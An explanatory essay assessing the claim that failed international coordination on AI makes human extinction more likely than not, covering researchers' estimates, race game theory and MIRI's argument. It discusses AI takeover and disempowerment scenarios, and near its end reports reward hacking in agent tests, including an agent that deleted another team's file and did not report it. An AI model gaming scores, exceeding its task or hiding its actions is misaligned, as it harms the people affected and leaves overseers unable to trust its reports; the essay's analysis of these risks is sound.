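# International coordination and the risk of human extinction from AI: how to judge the claim that failure makes extinction more likely than not

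## The claim, who makes it and what its terms mean

Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses humans at nearly every task, including science, strategy and persuasion. Nobody has built such a system, but the largest AI companies are trying to, and many researchers think they could succeed within a few years. Some of those researchers also think the attempt will probably kill everyone unless governments act together to restrain it. The general form of their position, the conditional claim, is that if international coordination on AI fails, human extinction is more likely than not. A person can accept this claim and still expect coordination to succeed.

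The worry starts from an unsolved technical problem called alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Alignment is hard because a modern system's behaviour comes from automated training rather than from rules that engineers write line by line. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, sometimes trillions, until the system does well at the tasks its makers set. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that nobody can then adjust those numbers by hand to give the system a particular goal. The fear is that if training produced a superintelligent system with aims its makers did not want, they would be unable to correct it.

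Companies keep developing advanced AI despite the risk. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the leading ones openly aim to build AI that can do anything a human can. Whoever does so first stands to gain a great deal, and states also have military and economic reasons to want the lead. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect governments to become more involved as AI grows in strategic importance. In one of the futures they describe, the US government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. Any company or state that stops alone loses its position while the others continue. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes the companies' dilemma as a choice between falling behind and losing control. Scher and Abecassis's group call it a collective action problem, meaning that each party does what looks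 sensible from its own position and together they produce a result none of them wants. This is why there is interest in an agreement between states.

### Who says it, and on what condition

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded the nonprofit Evitable, comes closest to stating the claim outright. In January 2026 he replied to a survey question about how societies might build resilience in the age of AI. Krueger (2026) objected that the questions seemed to assume humans would still exist. He said that AI was on course to surpass human intelligence in roughly five years, "absent a course correction", and that humanity could "be completely disempowered and go extinct" as a result. He did not consider this guaranteed, but thought it "could be more likely than not". His main remedy was an international ban on developing more powerful AI. He thought other measures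 might lower the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

By using "could be", Krueger said that extinction might well be more likely than not, which is a weaker claim than saying that it *is*. His tone had hardened by September, when Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'*, reported him calling for "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development". Frontier AI means the most capable systems of the day.

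MIRI's warning depends on a different condition. MIRI holds that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's present understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Barnett and Scher likewise treat loss of control as the default result of near-term superintelligence, and extinction as the likely consequence of losing control. Both statements are about technical knowledge, and neither covers the case where diplomacy fails but nobody manages to build superintelligence.

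Some people doubt that anyone will build superintelligence soon. Newport, a computer scientist, writes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that he does not believe agents built on today's language models can become superintelligent on their own. If that is right, states could fail to agree and humanity could survive, and MIRI's statement could still be true. To get from that statement to the claim that failed coordination makes extinction more likely than not, we also need to estimate the chance that failed coordination leads to superintelligence built on roughly present methods. If, for illustration, such a system had a 90% chance of causing extinction, the chance of anyone building it would have to exceed about 56% for the risk from this route to exceed one half.

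Nikola Jurkovic works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks. On Thanksgiving Day, 26 November 2026, he posted an open letter to his family on X titled "A Warning About AI to My Loved Ones". *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter's central claim that, "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development", humanity has about even odds of being "destroyed or disempowered before the end of 2030". Jurkovic also gave a 5 to 20% chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027, either because an AI system has taken over or because something has badly disrupted everyday life. He presented these as personal assessments and has acknowledged that he sees higher risks than many of his peers do.

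Press coverage lost much of that precision. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) kept the number and the date but left out the condition, and "risk to humanity" could refer to many different outcomes.

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a similar number for a different event. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) sees "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, and expects what people do in the next two to ten years to decide whether that happens. The figure, which Irving does not claim is precise, reflects how many basic disputes about AI remain open. Irving thinks development should be paused now.

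The warning that reached by far the largest audience came from Jacob Coxon. He resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, on 8 September 2026, after about three years of work on training models there and at its rival OpenAI. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In a later post in the same thread, reproduced in *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he described Anthropic as "locked in a race to get there first" because its people trust no one else to act responsibly. He suggested that the remedy might have to include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that several researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI backed the warning, while a Pentagon official dismissed it as a doom loop.

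Coxon's sentence describes what other people believe is possible and gives no probability. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, deliberately keeps the word "could", because warnings of this kind tend to become predictions of a specific date as people repeat them.

The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. He told Coxon in a reply that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Tom Gerken of the BBC added, in a report excerpted by The Overspill (2026), that Hubinger rated the risk from existing models as low and did not specify how AI might wipe people out.

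The table sets these statements beside the conditional claim.

| Statement | Condition | Outcome | Deadline | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conditional claim | International coordination fails | Extinction | None | Above 50% |
| Krueger | No course correction | Disempowerment and extinction | None; AI surpasses humans in about five years | "Could be" above 50% |
| MIRI | Superintelligence built with roughly present methods | Extinction | None | None; "expected outcome" |
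| Jurkovic, in Faisal | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Destruction or disempowerment | End of 2030 | About 50% |
| Irving | None | Everyone dies because of AI | None; two to ten years decide it | About 50% |
| Coxon, in Axios | None | AI "could" kill everyone | End of the decade | None |
| Hubinger, in Axios | None | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Above 10% |

None of the statements matches the top row in every column, and they differ enough that quoting one to support another is usually a mistake.

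Take the column of conditions. Irving and Hubinger attach none, so their figures have to cover every future they consider possible, including those in which states do agree. Write *E* for extinction, *F* for the failure of coordination and *C* for its success. The overall probability is then a weighted average:

P(*E*) = P(*E*|*F*) × P(*F*) + P(*E*|*C*) × P(*C*)

The upright bar means "given that", so P(*E*|*F*) is the conditional probability of extinction given failure, which the claim is about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Irving thought failure was 80% likely and put the chance of extinction at 10% even with an agreement. For the overall chance of extinction to be 50%, the chance given failure would have to be 60%, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5. On those assumptions, Irving's overall estimate of 50% would imply the conditional claim.

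Hubinger's figure gives a different result. If the overall probability of extinction were exactly 10% and failure were again 80% likely, the probability of extinction given failure could be at most 12.5%. A person with an overall figure of 10% can hold the conditional claim only if they think coordination has less than a 20% chance of failing. But Hubinger said *more* than 10%, and spoke only of the next decade, so his statement does not establish how likely he thinks extinction would be after a failure.

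### Extinction, disempowerment and takeover

Extinction means the death of every human being, so a disaster that killed nine people in ten would not count.

Speakers often fail to distinguish between extinction and other catastrophes. In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, gave a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead, and up to a 50-50 chance of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Neither figure is a probability of extinction. In September 2026 he said he expected superintelligence without more robust alignment to lead to a permanent loss of control, and that "most people could die" if that happened. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, so a probability of "doom" may include outcomes other than extinction.

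Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in the same exchange as Hubinger that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, found the parenthesis grimly funny and asked what could be similarly bad. The complaint is reasonable, because no one can assign a probability to an undefined outcome. The similarly bad outcome people most often have in mind is disempowerment, humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, whether or not people survive.

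If AI systems ran everything and nobody could take back control, several billion people might still go on living, perhaps comfortably. That would be disempowerment, not extinction. Some people would consider it almost as great a loss, and others would much prefer it to death, but a probability estimate has to separate the two, because "destroyed or disempowered" is always at least as likely as "destroyed" alone. Jurkovic's 50% covers both. One of the dangers he lists is that political and business leaders hand too much decision-making to machines, which most naturally suggests a future with people still in it. Unless extinction accounts for nearly all of his 50%, the probability of extinction implied by his letter is well below one half, and the letter can't serve as evidence for the conditional claim as worded.

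This distinction matters less to people who see disempowerment as a stage on the way to extinction. Even within MIRI, confidence in that view varies. Barnett and Scher wrote in May 2025 that an AI which disempowers humanity "likely" brings about extinction. Scher and colleagues wrote that permanent disempowerment would "plausibly" do so, a word that can describe probabilities well below 50%. They wrote that AI systems might kill people deliberately, for instance to prevent them from building rival systems, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that leave no room for human survival.

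Takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive power against human wishes, is narrower than disempowerment because people could also lose control in other ways. Krueger allows for a sudden "rogue AI" event and also for a gradual version, in which people give up their influence little by little without anyone having to seize it. Extinction does not strictly require a takeover either. Somebody might use AI to design a biological weapon, another of Jurkovic's scenarios, although Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive catastrophes of that sort. Barnett and Scher list a permanent human dictatorship built on AI separately from loss of control. Some humans would still be in control under such a dictatorship, though most people would have lost their say.

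Without a deadline or a named cause, "human extinction is more likely than not" is close to a truism, because the sun will burn out eventually. The conditional claim has to mean extinction *because of AI*. Gowers (2026) defines the risk this way before discussing it in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, and Irving words the estimate the same way. Adding a date makes a claim stronger. Davila Montenegro observes that predicting dangerous capabilities by 2030 is different from predicting that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard and that humanity will be gone by then. A person could accept the conditional claim with no deadline and still think Jurkovic's date of 2030 is far too early.

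### What counts as coordination, and when it has failed

International coordination means states jointly limiting AI development. It can range from shared rules and slower progress to a halt, meaning a binding, enforced stop to work that would make the most capable AI systems more capable. Supporters of the conditional claim usually want a halt or something close to it.

Failure is harder to define, partly because it too needs a date. States that sign nothing in 2027 may sign something in 2029. A workable rule is that coordination has failed if no joint limit by states binds the leading developers during the years when they are trying to build superintelligence. The rule should not also require the limit to be good enough to keep people alive, because then any agreement that ended in extinction would not count as coordination, and no event could count against the idea that coordination prevents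 extinction. The test has to use things an observer could see beforehand, such as which developers the agreement binds, what it forbids them to do, and whether there is any verification (a means for each party to check that the others comply).

If the United States and China agree to stop and every other country ignores them, coordination has succeeded by this rule, at least for the moment, because two states have jointly restrained the leading developers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would last. They estimate that an American pause alone might give around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement would likely hold for a couple of years before the next closest developer did. From then on, no agreement binds the leading developer and coordination has failed, so the verdict on the same treaty can change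 within a few years. Much depends on how the two governments use the interval. The same group expects that a determined coalition led by Washington and Beijing could bring in nearly everyone else or suppress the programmes of those who refused.

A joint limit needs at least two states, so a slowdown agreed among companies is not international coordination. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the pace of development, and Vennavally-Rao reported support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX. Krueger welcomed the calls but said the plans were "not going far enough, fast enough". According to paddo, Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing did not mean halting the training of models. Even a much stricter pact among companies would have no state as a party, and a company outside it could carry on as before. An arrangement between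 companies and a single government, such as the White House accord that six AI companies signed in October 2026 according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, is not international coordination either.

Jurkovic's letter calls for strict international rules, but his coin-toss estimate assumes only that there is no substantial and deliberate slowdown, and a deep enough pact between companies could provide one. If companies held back for ten years while governments did nothing, his estimate would no longer apply. The conditional claim still would, because governments would have failed to coordinate. Taken literally, that claim puts a world with a decade of extra safety research in the same class as a world with none.

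States might also slow one another down without an agreement. Barnett and Scher describe a future in which countries hold back because each threatens to sabotage the others' most advanced AI projects. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as middling in that future, high in an American race to dominance or under continued light regulation of private companies, and low under an internationally agreed halt. Mutual threats are not a joint limit, so coordination has failed in all of these futures except the agreed halt. Anyone who gives a single probability of extinction "if coordination fails" is averaging over three futures that Barnett and Scher do not consider equally dangerous, and the answer depends on how likely each one is.

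### "More likely than not" and "more likely than otherwise"

The conditional claim is that extinction is more likely than not if coordination fails, or P(*E*|*F*) > ½. A similar-sounding statement is that extinction is more likely if coordination fails than if it succeeds, or P(*E*|*F*) > P(*E*|*C*). Neither statement implies the other.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 4% without an agreement and 1% with one thinks failure quadruples the danger. That person has an obvious reason to want a treaty but rejects the conditional claim by a wide margin. A pessimist might say 70% in both cases, because they expect that states would cheat and someone would build superintelligence anyway. The pessimist accepts the conditional claim but has no reason to pursue diplomacy.

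Most people who campaign for an international agreement need to claim that extinction is more likely without one than with one, and many claim nothing more. According to Gowers, Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who announced a move into AI safety just after receiving a Fields Medal, admits that something like an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more for safety than any mathematics could. He can hold that view without thinking extinction more likely than not. Scher and colleagues do think extinction is likely on the present course, but they argue for their draft treaty from a much lower estimate. They write that many experts put the risk at around 10%, and that this is already unacceptable.

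Krueger asserts the comparison and leans towards the conditional claim without quite asserting it. He thinks extinction could be more likely than not without a change of course, and that an international ban would reduce the risk while lesser measures would leave it too high. A world whose governments manage to agree on AI would probably also differ from ours in other ways that help people survive, so the treaty may not account for all of the difference between the two probabilities in the comparison.

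## Why a race between rivals is thought to raise the danger

Most people who think extinction is more likely without an agreement expect that developers would race. They reason that safety takes time, so a developer that studies one system for months before building a stronger one will finish later than a developer that does not. If being first brings a large enough advantage, the slower developer's loss may be permanent. Each rival therefore cuts its precautions to keep up, and the others cut theirs in response. This collective action problem leaves all of them less safe than they would like. On this view, only an agreement that binds every serious competitor would remove this pressure.

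### What speed costs

The link between speed and danger is the best supported part of the argument. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates it with a case in which racing doubles the speed of development. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) Researchers would then have half as much time to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaced it, so they would know less when they reached each level of capability. A race also draws people and computing power away from safety research. Much of that research consists of tests meant to show a developer when to stop, which are of little use if the developer feels unable to.

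AI companies reply that researchers need capable systems to learn how to align them, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have planned to use AI for part of the alignment work. If the companies are right, slowing AI down would also slow safety research. But researchers could still do more safety work if they had more time with each generation of systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that laws, treaties and public debate don't speed up just because the technology does.

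There is less direct evidence that competitors give up safety for speed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. This is enough to establish a motive, but nobody has measured how much competition has reduced safety so far. Competition could even improve safety, as in the "race to the top" that Dario Amodei of Anthropic hopes for.

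Even well-meaning rivals can produce a reckless result, because they will disagree about what is safe and the least worried will go first. This is known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten developers independently assess a dangerous system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe and building it. The chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

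The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a broader argument of the same conditional form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but it cannot tell a ball's colour before drawing it or put it back afterwards.

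Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, the world has no reliable way to solve problems that need all states to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use almost any weapon. One such technology he imagines is a nuclear bomb that anybody could make from simple materials, which would call for very intrusive policing. Another, which the AI race resembles more closely, is a weapon that rewards whichever great power strikes first. The danger would then come from states themselves, so policing individuals would not help, and only some form of global governance could restrain the states.

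Bostrom's claim covers disasters far smaller than the extinction in the conditional claim, because he counts anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation. But his "extremely likely" is stronger than "more likely than not". He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis explains how a civilisation could survive every earlier technology without good global governance and then be unable to survive the next one, but it gives no independent reason to believe that superintelligence is a black ball.

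### A model with many teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the argument about racing into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first, and only that team's safety level affects the outcome. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

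A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The calculation is shortest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. All *n* teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting someone else win, so it gains ε*se*/μ. It also adds ε to the chance of disaster, but only in the cases where it wins, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

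*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If μ/(*en*) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams (*n*) and the enmity between them (*e*). It falls as μ grows, because a large μ describes a technology in which ability matters much more than cutting corners.

The paper gives separate formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, for illustration, the formulas produce these chances of disaster:

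| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, more enmity always raises the chance of disaster. More teams usually raise it too, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

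Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. When all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, so a leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution and one that is barely ahead takes almost none.

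That last result suggests that one responsible state could reduce the danger without an agreement, by getting so far ahead that it could take precautions without being overtaken. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States in 2024 to do this and then use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would work, because China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States pulled ahead, and afterwards would have to accept American terms or be disarmed without intolerable losses. The US government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the current administration does.

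The model shows that a race can produce a very high level of danger even though every team would prefer a low one. Nobody knows the real values of μ and *e*, so the percentages in the table are not forecasts. A "disaster" in the model need not kill everyone. The model also assumes that teams can go faster by taking less care over safety, so it is not evidence that they can.

### Two states, two speeds

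An example with only two rivals makes it easier to see when racing is a state's better option. Two equally capable states are about to build superintelligence, and each can go carefully or fast. The chance of disaster is 10% if the winner was careful and 30% if it went fast. States that move at the same speed each win half the time, but a fast state beats a careful one 90% of the time. Each state values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and the rival's safe win at *v*, which is 1 − *e* in the model above. The table gives the first state's expected payoff.

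| | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| First state careful | 0.45 + 0.45*v* | 0.09 + 0.63*v* |
| First state fast | 0.63 + 0.09*v* | 0.35 + 0.35*v* |

Take the column where the rival is careful. If the first state is careful too, the outcome is safe 90% of the time and each side wins half of those cases, which gives 0.45 + 0.45*v*. If it goes fast, it wins 90% of the time and 70% of those wins are safe, which gives 0.63. In the other 10% of cases the careful rival wins, safely nine times out of ten, which adds 0.09*v*. Speed pays if

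0.63 + 0.09*v* > 0.45 + 0.45*v*, so 0.18 > 0.36*v*, so *v* < 0.5.

Against a fast rival, speed pays if

0.35 + 0.35*v* > 0.09 + 0.63*v*, so 0.26 > 0.28*v*, so *v* < 0.93, roughly.

So if *v* is below 0.5, each state does better by going fast whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both were careful. At *v* = 0.3, for instance, each gets 0.585 when both are careful and only 0.455 when both are fast. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The states won't keep a promise to be careful here without some penalty for breaking it, because a state that expects the other to keep its word gains by cheating.

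If *v* is between 0.5 and 0.93, each state does best to be careful if its rival is careful and fast if its rival is fast, so both being careful and both being fast are stable outcomes. This is called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. At *v* = 0.7, for example, a state should be careful if it thinks there is more than about a 47% chance that its rival will be. Above 0.93, both states are careful without needing any assurance about the other.

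A state that is careful alone does very little to reduce the danger. If both states go fast, the chance of disaster is 30%. If only one switches to being careful, it loses the race nine times out of ten, and the chance falls only to 28%. Both must be careful for it to drop to 10%.

If the risk of going fast rises to 50%, going fast against a careful rival is worth 0.45 + 0.09*v*, which is less than 0.45 + 0.45*v* for any *v* above 0. Two careful states then have no reason to change course, so they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. This result depends on what the states *believe* the risk to be, because they base their choice on that belief. If *v* is 0.3 and the true risk of going fast is 50%, but both governments think it is 30%, they will race and the world will face a 50% chance of disaster. Had they known the true risk, they could both have stayed careful and kept the chance of disaster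 at 10%.

So the effect of information depends on what it is about. In the many-team model, teams become more reckless when they know more about their rivals' capabilities. But knowing more about the danger makes states more careful if the danger is high.

In this example a disaster is no worse than the worst possible victory by a rival (*v* = 0). Many people would say that extinction is far worse than losing, which makes racing less attractive. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, works through a version in which neither side builds anything if both hold back. If winning has value *W* and doom has value −*D*, building alone is worse than holding back once the probability of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). That is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The threshold doesn't depend on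 how bad losing would be, because a state whose rival has stopped cannot lose. A promise to halt therefore removes the fear of losing, while a promise to be careful does not, because in the two-state example somebody always builds superintelligence.

A further difficulty arises when one rival is well ahead of the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing and pausing, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For equal states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each does better to pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. Above that, each would pause even if the other raced. But when one state is well ahead,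 the leader may pause while the laggard keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake.

People who deal with each other repeatedly can often sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating if the other side cheats. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) explain why this threat works less well in a race to AGI. In their model, countries choose a speed in each round, any round might produce AGI, and the game ends when one does, so a country that wins by cheating can't be punished in a later round. Restraint can still last if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings enough benefits along the way. It becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, when it matters most.

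### Would states that understood the danger race at all?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the beliefs of those who advocate racing. They hold that superintelligence would let its first owner defeat even a nuclear-armed rival, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival. If they are right, the paper argues, any state that starts a project to build superintelligence gives its nuclear-armed rivals a reason to attack before it is finished. The builder could avoid this if its rivals did not understand what was coming, but then they would not be racing and there would be no need to beat them. It could try to keep the project secret, but that is hard when the project needs enormous data centres. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win themselves, but a contest that close would leave no time to spare for safety.

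The same belief also implies a greater risk that humans would lose control. An AI system could overpower every army and every competing AI only if its abilities had grown very suddenly, and sudden growth gives researchers the least time to adapt. Even if the system stayed under control, whoever commanded it could overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing is a game of trust. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

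Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the case for racing, correct it in stages, and reach the same conclusion. The table shows one state's payoff at each stage.

| | Neither races | Only this state races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
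| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They doubt that the winner could dominate, because rivals can steal an AI system, sabotage a project or catch up easily by copying. The numbers are meant only to show an order of preference. Adding the dangers of a race doesn't remove the prisoner's dilemma, since 4 is still more than 3 and 1 is still more than 0. Doubting the prize produces a tie. Restraint becomes strictly better only in the last row, because of the benefits of cooperation, but whether states can cooperate is the question in dispute. The table also understates the dangers to a lone racer, which would face many of the same ones. If those dangers lowered its payoff by more than one point, its 4 would fall below 3 and restraint would be better even without the benefits of cooperation.

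### Why they might race anyway

Governments may misjudge the risk. Katzke and Futerman's argument applies to well-informed states, but Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. Early success in aligning weaker systems could also make them complacent, much as decades without nuclear war have led people to trust deterrence more than they should. Roussel and colleagues think perceptions are improving, citing the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. But a government gives up very little by signing a declaration, so its signature is weak evidence of what else it would give up.

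States can also misjudge each other. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat America to superintelligence, and that much of the lobbying that promoted the story of a race came from the American technology industry. If America acts on that story, China may conclude that it has to race as well.

The winner of the race would get most of the benefit while everyone bears the risk, and the two rivals in the example ignore the harm a disaster would do to the rest of the world. Leaders' interests can also differ from their country's. Roussel and colleagues note that an American government has to think about the next presidential election, which can favour choices that are bad for the country in the long run. One commenter on the LessWrong post added that for an individual leader, building superintelligence quickly could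 be the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. A leader thinking about that might accept a risk that most citizens would refuse.

Distrust could keep a race going even if everyone judged the danger correctly. Katzke and Futerman give an example that works against their own conclusion. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that holding back leaves a 20% chance that China will build it. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, a government that cares only about national survival will choose the 10% risk. Katzke and Futerman reply that each state would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, and that verification could provide enough trust even if it was far from perfect.

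Without that trust, rivals may knowingly accept a very high risk. In the earlier two-state example with *v* at 0.3, neither state wants to be the first to speed up once both believe that speed carries more than a 38% risk of disaster. But if both are already going fast, neither wants to be the first to slow down until the risk passes about 76%. For states that see defeat as no better than extinction (*v* = 0), these thresholds rise to 50% and 82%. Between 50% and 82%, such states could stay in a race that each correctly expected to end in disaster more often than not.

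## Why superintelligence built in a race is expected to kill everyone

The models of racing assume some chance of disaster without explaining where it comes from. The best-known argument that the real chance is very high, and that disaster would mean extinction, comes from MIRI and from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. Their argument has five main premises:

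1. Developers can build superintelligence soon.
2. Training does not give developers precise control over a system's goals.
3. Developers cannot find and mend every flaw before the system is too strong to correct.
4. A superintelligence could overpower humanity.
5. Its aims would leave no room for human survival.

The conclusion needs all five, and MIRI is confident of all five. In *The Problem*, MIRI puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon, and says that domestic oversight in the United States and a few close allies would not be enough. Together these two statements amount to the claim that extinction is more likely than not if international coordination fails, and 90% is well above that threshold.

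### Developers can build superintelligence soon

MIRI would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. Irving expects it in roughly two to three years, according to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*.

MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. The birth canal limited the size of the human brain, but a company can often make an AI larger by connecting more chips. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. AI systems can also help design better AI systems, which would then be better at designing the next ones, and this loop could make progress very fast. MIRI cites the board game Go as a precedent, because within a year AI went from never beating a professional to never losing to one.

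Go is a convenient example, though, since chess programs took about three decades to get from beating amateurs to beating the world champion in 1997. The philosopher Toby Ord raises a more general doubt in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*: progress might level off as research problems get harder, even if AI could do all the research.

Recent AI progress supports MIRI's position. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) note that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) learned to do hours-long programming jobs in 2025, and that by March 2026 an Anthropic model could hack about as well as a state. A plateau would save humanity only if it came before AI surpassed people at nearly everything. Slower progress would help by giving alignment researchers more time, but the conditional claim has no deadline and could still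 come true later.

### Training does not give precise control over a system's goals

Gowers used to think the argument failed at this point. In a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, he objected that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone, and that it was far from clear that AI had any. He now thinks there are well-known answers to the arguments he made then.

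MIRI uses the chess program Stockfish to argue that an AI can pursue a goal whether or not it has feelings. Stockfish keeps playing for a win whatever its opponent does. Companies want the same persistence from an AI that runs a long project, because a system that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use.

The goals themselves are harder to predict. Training rewards behaviour, and a system could behave well in training for many reasons. MIRI compares this with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left more descendants but gave people a taste for sugar and fat rather than a single-minded desire for descendants. That taste helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but it now draws people to junk food. A superintelligence might likewise pursue something that coincided with good behaviour in training but has little to do with it elsewhere.

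Developers already see a milder form of this problem, called reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score without properly doing the job. The security startup Gray Swan began publishing test results on it in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in which an agent could tamper with the scoring, defeat the purpose of its task or cross a boundary. In one, an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

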